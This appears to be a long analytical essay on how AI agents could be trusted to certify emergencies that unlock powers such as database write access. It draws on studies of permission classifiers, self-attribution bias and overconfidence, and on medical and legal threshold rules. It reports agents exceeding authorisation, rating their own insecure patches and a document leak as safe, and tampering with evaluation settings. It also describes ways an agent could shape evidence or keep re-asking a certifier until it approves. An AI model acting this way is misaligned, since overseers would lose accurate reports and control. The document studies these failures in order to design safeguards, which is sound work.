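*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, tested auto mode on 128 requests written so that the user's aim was clear but the target, the extent of the change or the risk was not. Auto mode failed to stop 81 percent of the actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The paper does not treat this as contradicting Anthropic's 17 percent, because its requests were deliberately ambiguous and Anthropic's cases came from real work.

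The classifier also wrongly blocked 31.9 percent of the acceptable actions it reviewed in this test. It missed bad actions and blocked good ones at rates far above the March figures, which greater strictness alone would not explain, since a stricter reviewer would have missed fewer bad actions. The physicians who assessed mild Alzheimer's disease had the same difficulty with borderline patients. A reviewer's average accuracy on everyday cases is a poor guide to its accuracy on unclear ones, and an emergency at night is likely to be unclear.

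A reviewer may not know what a command will do. In *Shall We Approve?*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that first runs each command in an isolated copy of the agent's workspace, then shows a reviewing model the effects and undoes the command if the reviewer objects. On 682 tasks, harm occurred in 6.7 percent with this system and in at least 14.8 percent with each of six existing ones, including auto mode. Wu and colleagues replaced auto mode's classifier with another company's model, so their result applies more to the general approach than to Anthropic's product. The method also works only where a copy can substitute for the real system, so it can't take back a sent email or a payment.

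Models do much better when the authorisation is explicit. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (Jing, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI reviewers allow an action when the user has permission and block the same action when the user does not. On 1,215 requests governed by formal access policies, the best of three models was right 99.1 percent of the time, with one wrong approval and ten wrong refusals. Requiring a second model to agree removed the wrong approval but blocked 171 more legitimate requests, a much worse trade-off than the one calculated earlier for two doctors.

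Jing and colleagues also show that a count of blocked actions can make a reviewer look better than it is. When the question was presented in one way, a smaller model gave no usable answer to more than 70 percent of the requests. The system blocked all of those by default, which made the broken reviewer look safe. An owner who saw only that the agent had done nothing forbidden would not discover the problem until a legitimate request was blocked.

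## Experiments on models judging their own actions

In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model reviews each action without seeing the agent's justifications. A cheaper design has the agent review its own work. The agent writes a patch (a proposed code change) and then rates it in the same conversation, as many coding agents already do. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this distorts the review.

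### One action, two contexts

Self-attribution bias is the tendency to rate an action as safer or more correct when the conversation implies that the model has just taken it. In the baseline condition, the researchers started a new conversation, presented an action in the user's message and asked the model to rate it. In the "previous turn" condition, the action appeared as the model's own last reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the "same turn" condition, the model produced an action and rated it within one reply. Comparing ratings of the same action across conditions let the researchers separate the effect of the presentation from the quality of the action.

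Khullar and colleagues tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In the code correctness test, models tried to fix real bugs in open-source software, and each project's own tests showed which patches worked. In the code risk test, the researchers planted comments asking for insecure changes and kept only the patches in which the model had complied. In other tests, models dealt with phishing emails and fake virus warnings, or handled a company's email, where they could leak confidential documents.

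The code correctness results use AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen working patch has a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, counting a tie as half. A value of 1 means the ratings separate working patches from faulty ones perfectly, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

AUROC was 0.99 when the model rated a patch in a new conversation, 0.92 when it rated a patch from its previous turn, and 0.89 when it rated the patch in the same turn. Given one working and one faulty patch, the model ranked them in the wrong order about 1 time in 100 in a new conversation and 11 times in 100 in the same turn. AUROC fell because ratings rose more for faulty patches than for working ones; an equal rise for every patch would have left it unchanged.

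In one setting with planted comments, models were five times more likely to approve an insecure patch when it appeared to be their own. In some extreme cases, Claude Opus 4 rated leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common. Models also showed this bias when they had not freely chosen the action. *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer*, an earlier version of the work, reports that models rated clicking a phishing link as 20 percent less risky after researchers forced them to click it.

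Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before rating risky code and found that more reasoning did not consistently reduce the bias. Merely telling a model in a new conversation that it had written a patch usually changed its rating by less than half a point out of ten. A company would therefore gain little by deleting the agent's name from a log if the agent then reviewed the log in the conversation where it had acted.

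Certifying an outage differs from rating its own patch, because the agent did not cause the outage. Certifying that the engineer is unreachable is closer to these experiments, because the agent is partly rating its own effort to reach the engineer. The bias could also matter when the agent certifies that its repair has worked and the emergency is over. These are extrapolations, since no experiment yet seems to have asked a model to certify a condition that would give it lasting powers, and Khullar and colleagues acknowledge that even their action-rating tasks were simple and short.

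### Why prepared examples overstate reliability

Developers often test a reviewer on a fixed set of actions whose correct ratings they already know. Khullar and colleagues did this by inserting another model's patches into the conversation as if the reviewer had written them, and AUROC stayed at 0.99. The bias was largely absent, since it is strongest when the reviewer actually produced the action, perhaps because it somehow recognises its own work.

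A developer who relied on this test would expect about 1 misordered pair in 100 but get between 8 and 11 in use. Suppose the developer lets the agent merge any patch it rates 8 or higher, because faulty patches rarely scored that high in the test. When the agent rates its own patches, more of the faulty ones will reach 8, and the developer will have had no warning of this from the test.

The phishing and virus-warning scenarios were exceptions to this pattern, because models were lenient towards prepared actions as well. Still, it is fairly clear from these results that a company rehearsing outages can't learn how an agent judges its own phone calls by replaying last year's incident with an engineer's calls in the log. The drill has to let the agent make the calls, and somebody must then decide independently whether they were adequate.

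### Self-preference and deception

Self-preference is a model's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of others, as when an agent ranks its own repair script above an engineer's better one. An agent shows self-attribution bias if it rates the same script higher just after writing it than in a new conversation. A company could remove an agent's self-attribution bias without removing its self-preference.

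A strong model may prefer its own answers because they are better, which can make self-preference look worse than it is. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) makes this criticism of early studies. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, avoided the problem by using requirements that a program could check, such as "no commas" or a particular software test. They counted how often judges passed outputs that had failed. On the coding tests, GPT-5 was about 20 times more likely to pass its own failed code than failed code from unrelated models.

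That ratio starts from a low base, since GPT-5 was right about 97 percent of the individual tests. The model may also be repeating a misunderstanding of the problem rather than favouring its own code. The faulty code passes either way, but starting a new conversation would not correct a misunderstanding the model brings with it.

Hiding which model wrote each answer does little to correct models' bias toward their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found that every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did. Revealing the models' identities reduced the bias by about 8 percent.

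A model can show either bias without being deceptive. Researchers worry that a scheming model, one that secretly pursues its own aims, might deliberately approve harmful actions by copies of itself. Khullar and colleagues think their models were very unlikely to be doing this, but the result was similar, because the models let through bad actions they had taken themselves. So even proof that an agent is honest would not make its certificates reliable, and a lenient self-review in the logs is not good evidence that the agent was lying.

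### Contrary results and newer models

Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, studied ten more recent models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The models chose ingredients for a story from a shared list and then judged one another's choices. When the judges did not know which model had made a selection, self-preference disappeared after the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and excluded two judges that gave nearly everything the same scores. However, calling a selection "your own" instead of "another language model's" raised its average score by about 0.4 points on a seven-point scale, regardless of which model had made it.

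The apparent conflict with the finding that labels have little effect is partly about what counts as little. As a share of the scale, 0.4 points out of seven is close to half a point out of ten. A choice of story ingredients also has no correct score, so a label has more room to influence the judge.

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, report a more direct challenge. A model wrote a draft that broke an instruction, then decided in the same conversation whether to accept a correction that a program had verified. Models rejected 15.3 percent of the corrections to their own drafts, while other models judging the same 85 drafts rejected 20.4 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment used older, mid-range models and could not rule out effects smaller than about 13 percentage points. Accepting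 a specific correction is probably also easier than noticing one's own mistake, which a self-certifying agent would have to do.

Anthropic has tested whether its newer models favour transcripts labelled as Claude's. According to *Section 4b*, a summary of part of the safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, that model and Claude Opus 4.6 rated a transcript less than 0.2 points out of ten higher when told that Claude had written it. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 showed more bias. But labels had little effect in Khullar's experiments, even on models that were strongly biased in other ways, so a low score on this test does not show that a model would fairly judge something it had just done. Nobody seems to have repeated Khullar's full design on the models of late 2026.

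### "I am able to handle this"

A company might add another trigger condition to the grant, allowing the agent to write to the database only if it can fix the fault. To certify this condition, the agent has to predict whether it will succeed, and several studies have tested how well models make such predictions.

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying. All the models overestimated their success rate. Most were somewhat better than chance at telling which tasks they could solve, but this ability generally did not improve in newer and larger models, except in the Claude family. In a second experiment, models could accept or decline jobs that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates,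 so they did poorly mainly because those estimates were too high.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) also asked for forecasts after the work was done, giving each finished patch to a new agent running on the same model that had written it. GPT-5.2-Codex gave its patches a 73 percent chance of success on average, but only 35 percent worked. Gemini 3 Pro's average estimate was 77 percent, and 22 percent of its patches worked. For Claude Opus 4.5, the average estimate was 61 percent, and 27 percent worked.

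AUROC in these reviews was between 0.51 and 0.58, barely better than chance, although the reviewing agent started in a new context. The tasks, prompts and tools differed from Khullar's, so the figures are not directly comparable. But the low scores suggest that the 0.99 baseline depended on fairly easy cases. On hard ones, a model may miss a faulty patch no matter where it appears.

A threshold requiring the agent to put its chance of success at 70 percent or more would have let through most of the failures in Kaddour's tests. Across those tests, 62 percent of the predictions on failed tasks were at least that high.

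Some newer models overrate their own work, while others underrate it. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) asked agents to score their attempts at rebuilding programs from the compiled version. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 rated themselves about 20 points too high out of 100, and GPT-5.6 Sol also overrated itself. Claude Opus 5 usually rated itself too low, typically by more than 10 points. On one program, however, Opus 5 and Sol both guessed about 70 when their real scores were 7 and 14.5. An agent that underrates itself would more often fail to activate a power it could have used well, and a company that subtracts 20 points from every agent's estimate would make that worse.

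Less capable models can make less accurate forecasts. *Blind Spots* (2026) found that models' forecasts on command-line tasks exceeded their real success rates by 13 to 41 percentage points. On the harder set of tasks, the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell. An agent's forecast may therefore be least reliable in an unusually difficult outage.

#### Better ways to ask

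The wording of the question makes some difference. Kaddour and colleagues told reviewing agents to look for bugs before giving an estimate, which reduced overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points. Claude's and Gemini's estimates seemed to fall more for faulty patches than for working ones, though the difference could have been chance. GPT's estimates fell about equally for both, so the instruction lowered its confidence without improving its ability to tell them apart. A simple statistical correction based on past results brought GPT's estimates much closer to its real success rate. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that asking a model what a generic AI agent would do predicts the model's behaviour at least as well as asking about the model itself, with much less bias in the model's favour.

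Training can help too. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) rewarded a small model for stating a confidence that matched whether it eventually completed the task. On recorded attempts at two text-based games and a simulated online shop, AUROC rose from near chance to between 0.68 and 0.85. But in both games, a formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output did at least as well. Further tests showed that the model had mainly learned which tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. Much of what it had learned resembles a track record, which a company could keep itself by counting how many of the agent's past repairs of each kind had worked.

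### New sessions and second models

The obvious first remedy for self-attribution bias is to start a new conversation. In a chart Khullar posted in the online discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, models in a new context were little more lenient towards their own patches than towards other models' patches. The post describes the failure as relatively easy to avoid this way.

It is less certain that reviewing in a new session helps a model find errors. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6, and gave each review a score that combines how many errors it found with how many of its findings were real. A new session of Claude scored higher than a second review in the original session, but not significantly higher than a single review in the original session.

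Song then added reviewers from other companies in *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026). GPT-5.4 did not score significantly better than a new session of Claude, but the two found partly different errors. Together, one review from each caught 56.7 percent of the errors, compared with 42.7 percent for two new sessions of Claude. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. A cheaper Google model did no better than Claude reviewing its own work. These are small studies by one author, who had to discard a batch of doubtful records.

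Models from different companies can also make the same mistake. In Kaddour's tests, GPT, Gemini and Claude agreed for 87 percent of tasks when predicting whether an attempt would succeed, but only 13 percent of those shared predictions were correct. The doctors who assessed borderline patients disagreed, so anyone comparing their findings could see there was a problem. When the researchers told the models to look for problems, they agreed on 44 percent of tasks and were right in 38 percent of those cases. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote among five models from different families reduced self-preference but didn't eliminate it.

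A second model's judgment also depends on the evidence it receives. Suppose the agent's network connection fails, so its checks of a healthy site fail too. If the agent sends those results to a new session and to another company's model, all three may reasonably conclude that the site is down. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026) argues that an evaluator should grade what external systems have recorded, because the agent's own account can mislead the evaluator. In the server example, that would mean checking the site from a connection the agent does not use.

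An AI judge can reach an unsound finding even with direct access to good evidence. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) describes a judge that inspected an agent's work itself and confirmed that all 21 files were in their new folders. It had confirmed the same fact in an earlier run, but this time the researchers had added a biasing cue. The judge marked the requirement as unmet, based on an interpretation it called "debatable", and scored the work at 45 percent.

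## Comparing the cost of false activation and failure to activate

People have settled very differently how sure a certifier must be, and who keeps control while others argue about the finding.

| Arrangement | Certifier | What the certifier gains | Standard of proof | Who holds power during a dispute | Can activation be undone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Springing power (uniform Act) | Whoever the principal names, possibly the agent; otherwise usually a physician | Control of the property, if the agent certifies | None stated | The agent, unless the principal revokes or a court steps in | Yes, but good-faith deals stand |
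| Health care proxy (New York) | Attending practitioner, never the agent | No new power | "Reasonable degree of medical certainty" | The patient, until a court rules | Yes, but treatment may be permanent |
| Twenty-Fifth Amendment, section 4 | Vice president and cabinet majority | The president's powers, for the vice president | None stated; two-thirds of each house to sustain | The vice president, on the drafters' reading | Yes, but decisions may be permanent |
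| Presumed death (Ohio) | Probate court | Nothing, though applicants usually gain | Court "satisfied" of the absence or peril | The heirs, after the decree | Within three years; the marriage stays dissolved |
| Presumed death (England and Wales) | High Court | Nothing, though applicants often gain | Balance of probabilities | Nobody new, until appeals end | Yes, but the marriage stays ended and property orders are rare after five years |
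| Claude Code's auto mode | A separate AI model | Nothing | Evidence that the user authorised the action | The user; a blocked action does not run | Depends on the action |

The English standard comes from case law. *Christopher Ashford Reynolds v Paulene Saul* (The National Archives) requires the applicant to show that the claim is more likely true than not. New York's standard sounds much stricter, but it sets no numerical threshold. How strict a standard should be depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

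### The threshold rule

Let p be the probability that the trigger condition holds, given the available evidence. Let F be the cost of false activation and M the cost of failure to activate, both compared with making the right decision.

A certifier who activates the power is wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected cost is (1 − p)F. A certifier who refuses is wrong with probability p, at an expected cost of pM. Activating is cheaper when (1 − p)F < pM. Adding pF to both sides gives F < p(F + M), so the certifier should activate when

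p > F/(F + M).

The probability threshold for activation depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If a false activation costs ten times as much as a failure to activate, the threshold is 10/11. If the two errors cost the same, the threshold is one half, which is the balance of probabilities. A court that uses that standard in effect treats the two errors as equally bad.

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whether to treat a disease they haven't confirmed. The physicians Pauker and Kassirer devised the medical form of the rule. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) restates their rule that a doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds 1/(1 + B/H). B is the net benefit of treating a patient who has the disease, and H is the net harm of treating one who doesn't. Failing to treat a sick patient forgoes B, so B corresponds to M and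 H to F, and the two formulas are the same.

Doctors may treat malaria even when it is not very probable, because it can kill quickly, but they want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* gives both examples and says doctors usually weigh the harms of unnecessary treatment and failure to treat by intuition. Djulbegovic and colleagues report that few doctors use the formula for calculating action thresholds, because its results have seemed implausibly far from the thresholds doctors apply.

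They attribute part of the gap to double counting. The formula assumes that the costs don't depend on p, which is false when doctors define a disease by the outcome that treatment should prevent, such as another blood clot. A company could make the same mistake by wording its trigger condition as "an outage that will lose us a lot of orders". The probability p would then already reflect the lost orders, and counting them again in M would make activation look better than it is.

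### Full and interim powers in the server example

Suppose that wrongly giving the AI agent write access to the production database costs the company $200,000 on average, mostly from damaged customer records. Leaving a real outage until the staff arrive costs $20,000. The threshold for p is 200,000/220,000, or 0.91. If p is 0.6 based on the evidence, activating has an expected cost of 0.4 × $200,000 = $80,000, while refusing has an expected cost of 0.6 × $20,000 = $12,000. The company should refuse write access even though the site is probably down and the engineer unreachable.

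Suppose instead that the agent could receive an interim power to restart servers and run the site from a read-only copy of the database for an hour. Using this power by mistake would interrupt some customers and cost $5,000. In a real outage it would save $15,000 of the $20,000, so withholding it would cost $15,000. The threshold falls to 5,000/(5,000 + 15,000), or 0.25. At the same p of 0.6, using the interim power costs $2,000 on average and withholding it costs $9,000.

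The interim power can be activated on weaker evidence because it avoids nearly all the harm of a mistake and gives up only a quarter of the benefit. Its effects are mostly reversible, so the harm largely stops when somebody notices the error. Making a power smaller doesn't lower the threshold if the harm and the benefit shrink in the same proportion. If the company gave the agent write access to a tenth of the database, F might fall to $20,000 and M to $2,000, and the threshold would still be 0.91.

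Under the New York statute published on the State Senate's website, a finding that a patient cannot make health care decisions does not count as a finding of incapacity for any other purpose. This limits the harm of a mistaken finding, which can lead to unwanted treatment but cannot by itself cause the patient to lose their house.

An interim power also weakens the case for the full one. Once the read-only copy has saved $15,000, write access can prevent only the remaining $5,000 of the outage's cost. The threshold for opening the database then rises from 0.91 to 200,000/205,000, or about 0.98. A company that grants both powers should therefore require stronger evidence to move the agent from the interim power to the full one than it would have required to activate the full power at the start.

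#### Checking before acting

The rule applies when the certifier has no way to learn more. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making*, considered doctors who can also order a test, and derived two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should withhold treatment if the probability is below the lower threshold, treat at once if it is above the upper one, and test first if it is between them.

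Suppose the company can pay an outside contractor $500 to check the site and the engineer's phones, and that the contractor is always right. When p is low, the alternative is to refuse, at an expected cost of pM, so the check is worth buying once p exceeds 500/20,000, or 2.5 percent. When p is high, the alternative is to activate, and the check is worth buying until 1 − p falls below 500/200,000, or p exceeds 99.75 percent. Even at p = 0.95, which is high enough to open the database under the simple rule, opening it without a check has an expected cost of $10,000. Real contractors make mistakes and take time, so the range would be narrower, but a cheap check is still worth buying over most of it. The interim power can limit losses while the contractor checks.

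### A 25 percent threshold in English law

English judges have argued about a similar threshold for people who may lack capacity. A final finding of incapacity requires proof on the balance of probabilities. While a case is pending, section 48 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* lets the court make interim orders if "there is reason to believe" that the person lacks capacity and it is in the person's best interests to act without delay.

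In 2023 Mr Justice Mostyn put the interim test at "not less than 25%", according to the barristers' chambers 7BR (2023). The case concerned LD, a man in his forties with Down's syndrome and a severe learning disability. Only his mother and an engineer who visited in April 2023 had seen him since 2020. The local authority wanted to enter the home, by force if necessary, and take him somewhere safe for an assessment. A senior social worker, who had apparently never met LD, concluded from his records that he was "highly likely" to lack capacity.

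Mostyn's figure of 25 percent matches the interim threshold in the server example only by coincidence. He compared the test with the one for interim injunctions, "a real prospect of success", and did not derive the figure from the harm each error would do. Under the threshold rule, 25 percent is right if wrongly intervening does a third as much harm as wrongly holding back. That ratio seems plausible for an order that lets a doctor in to examine LD, but much less plausible for one that forcibly removes a capable man from his home.

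The barristers at 7BR object that the court could act even if there were a 75 percent chance that the person had capacity, and that Mostyn did not explain how to measure a 25 percent chance that they lacked it. The first objection is weaker than it sounds, because a low threshold can be correct when the order is mild and the danger is serious. The second is stronger, because two judges reading the same records may reach quite different probabilities. The 25 percent threshold may not have mattered for LD, because a person who is "highly likely" to lack capacity would meet a much stricter test.

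According to Cornerstone Barristers' *Court of Protection*, Mr Justice Hayden had already resisted a low interim test in 2017, when he wrote that even a "serious" possibility of incapacity did not reflect the test's rigour. Later in 2023 another judge, John McKendrick KC, held that section 48 "needs no gloss", though its test is lower than the balance of probabilities. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *The Court of Protection faces an agonising dilemma* describes that case, in which Mr K, aged 60, refused all help despite leg ulcers so severe that he risked losing both legs. Taking him to hospital by force would have endangered his heart. McKendrick approved assessment and treatment at his care home, with restraint as a last resort, and left the question of hospital for a further hearing.

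McKendrick's approach fits the threshold rule better than a single percentage does. He began with the less dangerous intervention and delayed the more dangerous one until he had better evidence. A company following this approach would set a separate threshold for each power an AI agent might receive, instead of a single confidence level for declaring an emergency.

### When justified requests are rare

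A certifier can judge most requests correctly and still be wrong in most of its approvals. Suppose agents at many companies make 1,000 requests for write access, and the trigger condition holds for 50 of them. The certifier approves 95 percent of the justified requests and 17 percent of the unjustified ones. It therefore approves about 48 justified requests and 162 unjustified ones, so only about 23 percent of its approvals are correct.

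These rates are illustrative. The 17 percent is auto mode's miss rate for overreaching actions in Anthropic's March test, which did not involve certifying outages. The other rates are assumptions.

The share is low because real triggers are rare. If 500 of the 1,000 requests were justified, the same certifier would be right in 85 percent of its approvals. Emergencies in which the engineer can't be reached are presumably rare, so a company can't judge a certifier from a test in which half the cases are real.

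Requiring approval from a second certifier helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first one's. About 45 justified requests and 27 unjustified ones then get through, so 62 percent of approvals are right. Refusals of justified requests rise from 2.5 to 4.9. A second certifier that makes exactly the same errors as the first has no effect.

Using the costs from the server example, the company can compare these arrangements with refusing every request.

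| Arrangement | Unjustified requests approved | Justified requests refused | Share of approvals that are right | Total cost, write access | Total cost, interim power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse everything | 0 | 50 | – | $1,000,000 | $750,000 |
| One certifier | 161.5 | 2.5 | 23% | $32,350,000 | $845,000 |
| Two with identical errors | 161.5 | 2.5 | 23% | $32,350,000 | $845,000 |
| Two with independent errors | 27.5 | 4.9 | 62% | $5,590,000 | $210,000 |
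| Four with independent errors | 0.8 | 9.3 | 98% | $344,000 | $143,000 |

With one certifier, the company would do better to refuse every request, even for the interim power, because 23 percent is just below the 25 percent threshold. With two independent certifiers, the interim power is clearly worthwhile, but write access, which needs 91 percent, is not. A third would raise the share to 90 percent, which is still slightly too low. Four would be enough, but they would refuse nearly one in five real emergencies.

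#### How independent AI certifiers are likely to be

Four AI models with unrelated errors would be hard to find. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. When one model graded others, it overrated those less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it had made the same mistake.

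Combining many models does not necessarily solve the problem. If 15 models were each right 75 percent of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 98 percent of the time. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5 percent. On 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the correct answer, but the majority often outvoted it. Models that failed a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time.

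*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) found that models from OpenAI and Anthropic sometimes gave the same wrong answer with high confidence, so high confidence does not rule out a shared error. That comparison used only 46 questions.

None of these figures can be used directly in the calculation about outages, because they mostly describe which wrong answer models choose when they are wrong, and a certifier that must answer yes or no has only one wrong answer available. A company needs to know how often the second certifier approves requests that the first wrongly approved. If it approved half of them instead of 17 percent, the share of right approvals would be 36 percent rather than 62. The two certifiers would probably make some of the same mistakes, since auto mode's classifier and its human testers also seemed to miss some of the same commands.

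### Irreversible harm

The threshold rule uses average costs, which can hide the risk of a rare disaster. If F is $200,000, every false activation might cost about that much, or 99 in 100 might cost nothing and the other $20 million, which might put the company out of business. The rule gives the same threshold in both cases, although most owners would much prefer the first.

A company can partly correct for this by giving F extra weight. Djulbegovic and colleagues adapt the medical formula this way for patients who fear a treatment's harms more, or less, than the disease. Tripling F's weight raises the threshold for write access to 0.97 and the threshold for the interim power to 0.5. The weight is a judgement about how much risk the owners will bear, so they should set it before the outage.

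The rule also treats refusal as final, when it usually isn't. A certifier who refuses at 3:10 can still approve at 3:20, whereas deleting a database that has no backup is permanent. If the $20,000 loss builds up evenly over five hours, a ten-minute delay costs about $670. When the choice is between acting now and looking again in ten minutes, M is that smaller figure, which pushes the threshold for an irreversible act very close to 1. This doesn't apply where the harm comes all at once, as in Senator Bayh's missile example, because even a short delay could bring the full loss.

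### An agent that influences the evidence

In the formula, p depends on the evidence, but an AI agent may decide what evidence to gather. Suppose that before anyone calls, there is a 20 percent chance that the engineer is unreachable. A reachable engineer misses one call in ten to their main phone and half the calls to an old number. An unanswered call raises the probability that they are unreachable to 71 percent if it was to the main phone, but only to 33 percent if it was to the old number. If the agent calls the old number and reports "no answer", a certifier who assumes it called the main phone will greatly overestimate p. The report would be true, and the agent need not have intended to mislead anyone.

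The agent can also choose when to ask. If it starts asking on many more doubtful nights, and the total rises to 2,000 requests while the number of justified ones stays at 50, the share of approvals that are correct falls from 23 to 13 percent, even though the certifier is just as accurate as before. A company that measured its certifier in the first month could therefore be relying on a figure that is out of date because the agent's behaviour has changed.

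Repeated requests can make false activation more likely. If each request about a healthy site had an independent 17 percent chance of approval, an agent that asked five times would succeed at least once 61 percent of the time. A certifier given identical evidence would probably repeat its first answer, but the agent can change the wording or add another log. Anthropic describes auto mode's limit on blocked actions as a backstop against an agent "repeatedly pushing towards an outcome the user wouldn't want." The certifier should also see earlier refusals, because a request that has failed four times is weaker evidence of an emergency than the same request made once.

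### Costs that fall on other people

The rule counts all costs, whoever pays them, but a certifier may count only some. Suppose a false activation costs $200,000, of which customers bear $150,000, and the company counts only its own $50,000. Its threshold falls from 0.91 to 50,000/70,000, or 0.71. At p = 0.8, the company would open the database, although refusing would have a much lower expected total cost.

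A certifier can also be biased against activation. A doctor who certifies a principal's incapacity risks a lawsuit if the finding is wrong and loses little by declining to sign, which is one reason springing powers take effect late. An AI agent suffers no loss from either error. If its developers reward it only for restoring service, they have in effect set F to zero, so any evidence at all is enough to activate.

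The law on missing people can require some of those who benefit from a finding of death to insure against its being wrong. Under section 13 of the Presumption of Death Act 2013, a judge can order a trustee to buy insurance against claims that would arise if the court later revoked the declaration. Section 14 lets a life insurer require the person receiving a lump sum to buy a policy that would repay the insurer. The company selling that policy would presumably charge more if it doubted the death, so the premium reflects an estimate of p by a company that loses money if that estimate is too high.

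## What independent certification of an AI agent would require

A certifier is independent if it gains nothing from the finding, the agent cannot influence it, and its errors differ from the agent's. Even a careful independent certifier can wrongly approve access to a database if the agent produced the evidence, and the access can do lasting harm if nobody ends it afterwards. Researchers have published several designs since 2025 for handling evidence and ending access, but few have tested them.

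### A trigger that an outsider can check

A condition such as "the site is down and the on-call engineer is unreachable" leaves a lot to judgement. The grant could instead require that checks from three cities have failed for five minutes, and that the engineer has not answered calls to two numbers or a message in the team's chat for fifteen minutes. Someone unfamiliar with the company's systems could verify all of this.

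However, the wording can also fit a night that is not an emergency. For example, planned maintenance would cause the same checks to fail. The company can reduce this risk by testing the wording against its past incidents before it signs the grant.

*Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes how a permission system could apply such a trigger. Software usually delegates access with a token, a digital pass whose contents don't change after it is issued. Ibrahim and Li instead treat delegation as a contract with conditions, such as "expires in 10 seconds", and their system rechecks those conditions at every request. If the site recovers at 3:30, a write at 3:31 fails. They give proofs that the added rules preserve a company's existing access decisions, and they measured the extra running time on large artificial sets of permissions. The system still needs a reliable outside source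 for its facts about the site.

### Evidence the agent cannot produce

AI agents changed evaluation settings during an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, so a company should not assume that an agent will leave alone the evidence others use to judge it. Locking the logs is not enough, because an agent can also influence genuine evidence by choosing how it acts.

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, worked out when a demand for evidence really limits an agent. In their design, the principal fixes a ceiling, B, which is the largest set of powers the agent can ever hold under the grant. The agent starts with fewer. It can give up powers freely but needs specified evidence to gain any, and the permission system grants only the part of a proposal that lies within the ceiling:

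active powers = proposed powers ∩ B

Suppose B contains reading logs, restarting servers and writing to the orders table. An agent that proposes to restart servers and delete backups gets permission only to restart servers, however good its evidence is, because B doesn't contain deleting backups.

Zhang and Zhang work out which powers an agent could gain under the ceiling. They start with its initial powers and ask what evidence it could generate by using them. They add every power that this evidence would unlock, then repeat the question with the larger set until it stops growing. If the agent can produce all the required evidence itself, the set grows to include every power the ceiling allows, and requiring evidence gives no protection against a hijacked agent. If write access requires a signature from someone outside the agent's control, the set excludes write access until that person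 signs.

In the server example, this method shows that the agent could create the condition for its own expanded powers. It cannot alter the checks that run from three cities, but because it can restart servers, it can take the site down, and the checks will then correctly report an outage. The grant should therefore apply only to outages that began before the agent's first restart that night. The permission system, not the agent, should also call the engineer.

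Zhang and Zhang prove that their agent cannot exceed the ceiling, but the proof makes demanding assumptions. Every protected action must pass through a monitor that the agent cannot change and that never underestimates what an action will do. They report no measurements. The company would also have to pay for a second monitoring system that has less information about its servers than the agent does. The certifier can still use the agent's diagnosis as a lead to check.

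### A certifier with no stake and different errors

*No Certificate, No Execution* (Liu Yanglet, Wang and Capponi, 2026) divides the work among a generator that proposes a plan, a certifier that checks it against the policy, and an executor that carries out only certified plans. The agent may supply logs and arguments, but its own explanation can't authorise the plan. The certifier may be a program, a human reviewer or an outside auditor, and it can decline to rule on a case it cannot decide.

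Liu Yanglet and colleagues use "certificate" to mean approval of a planned series of actions along with the supporting evidence, which covers more than a finding that the site is down. This is an advantage because a certifier who sees a plan to restore 3,200 damaged orders from the 2:40 backup can judge the repair as well as the emergency.

They measure a certifier by two errors that correspond to false activation and failure to activate. Let g be the share of proposals that the policy forbids. Let u be the share that the policy forbids but the certifier approves, and m the share that the policy allows but the certifier refuses. The certifier then approves a share

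y = 1 − g − m + u

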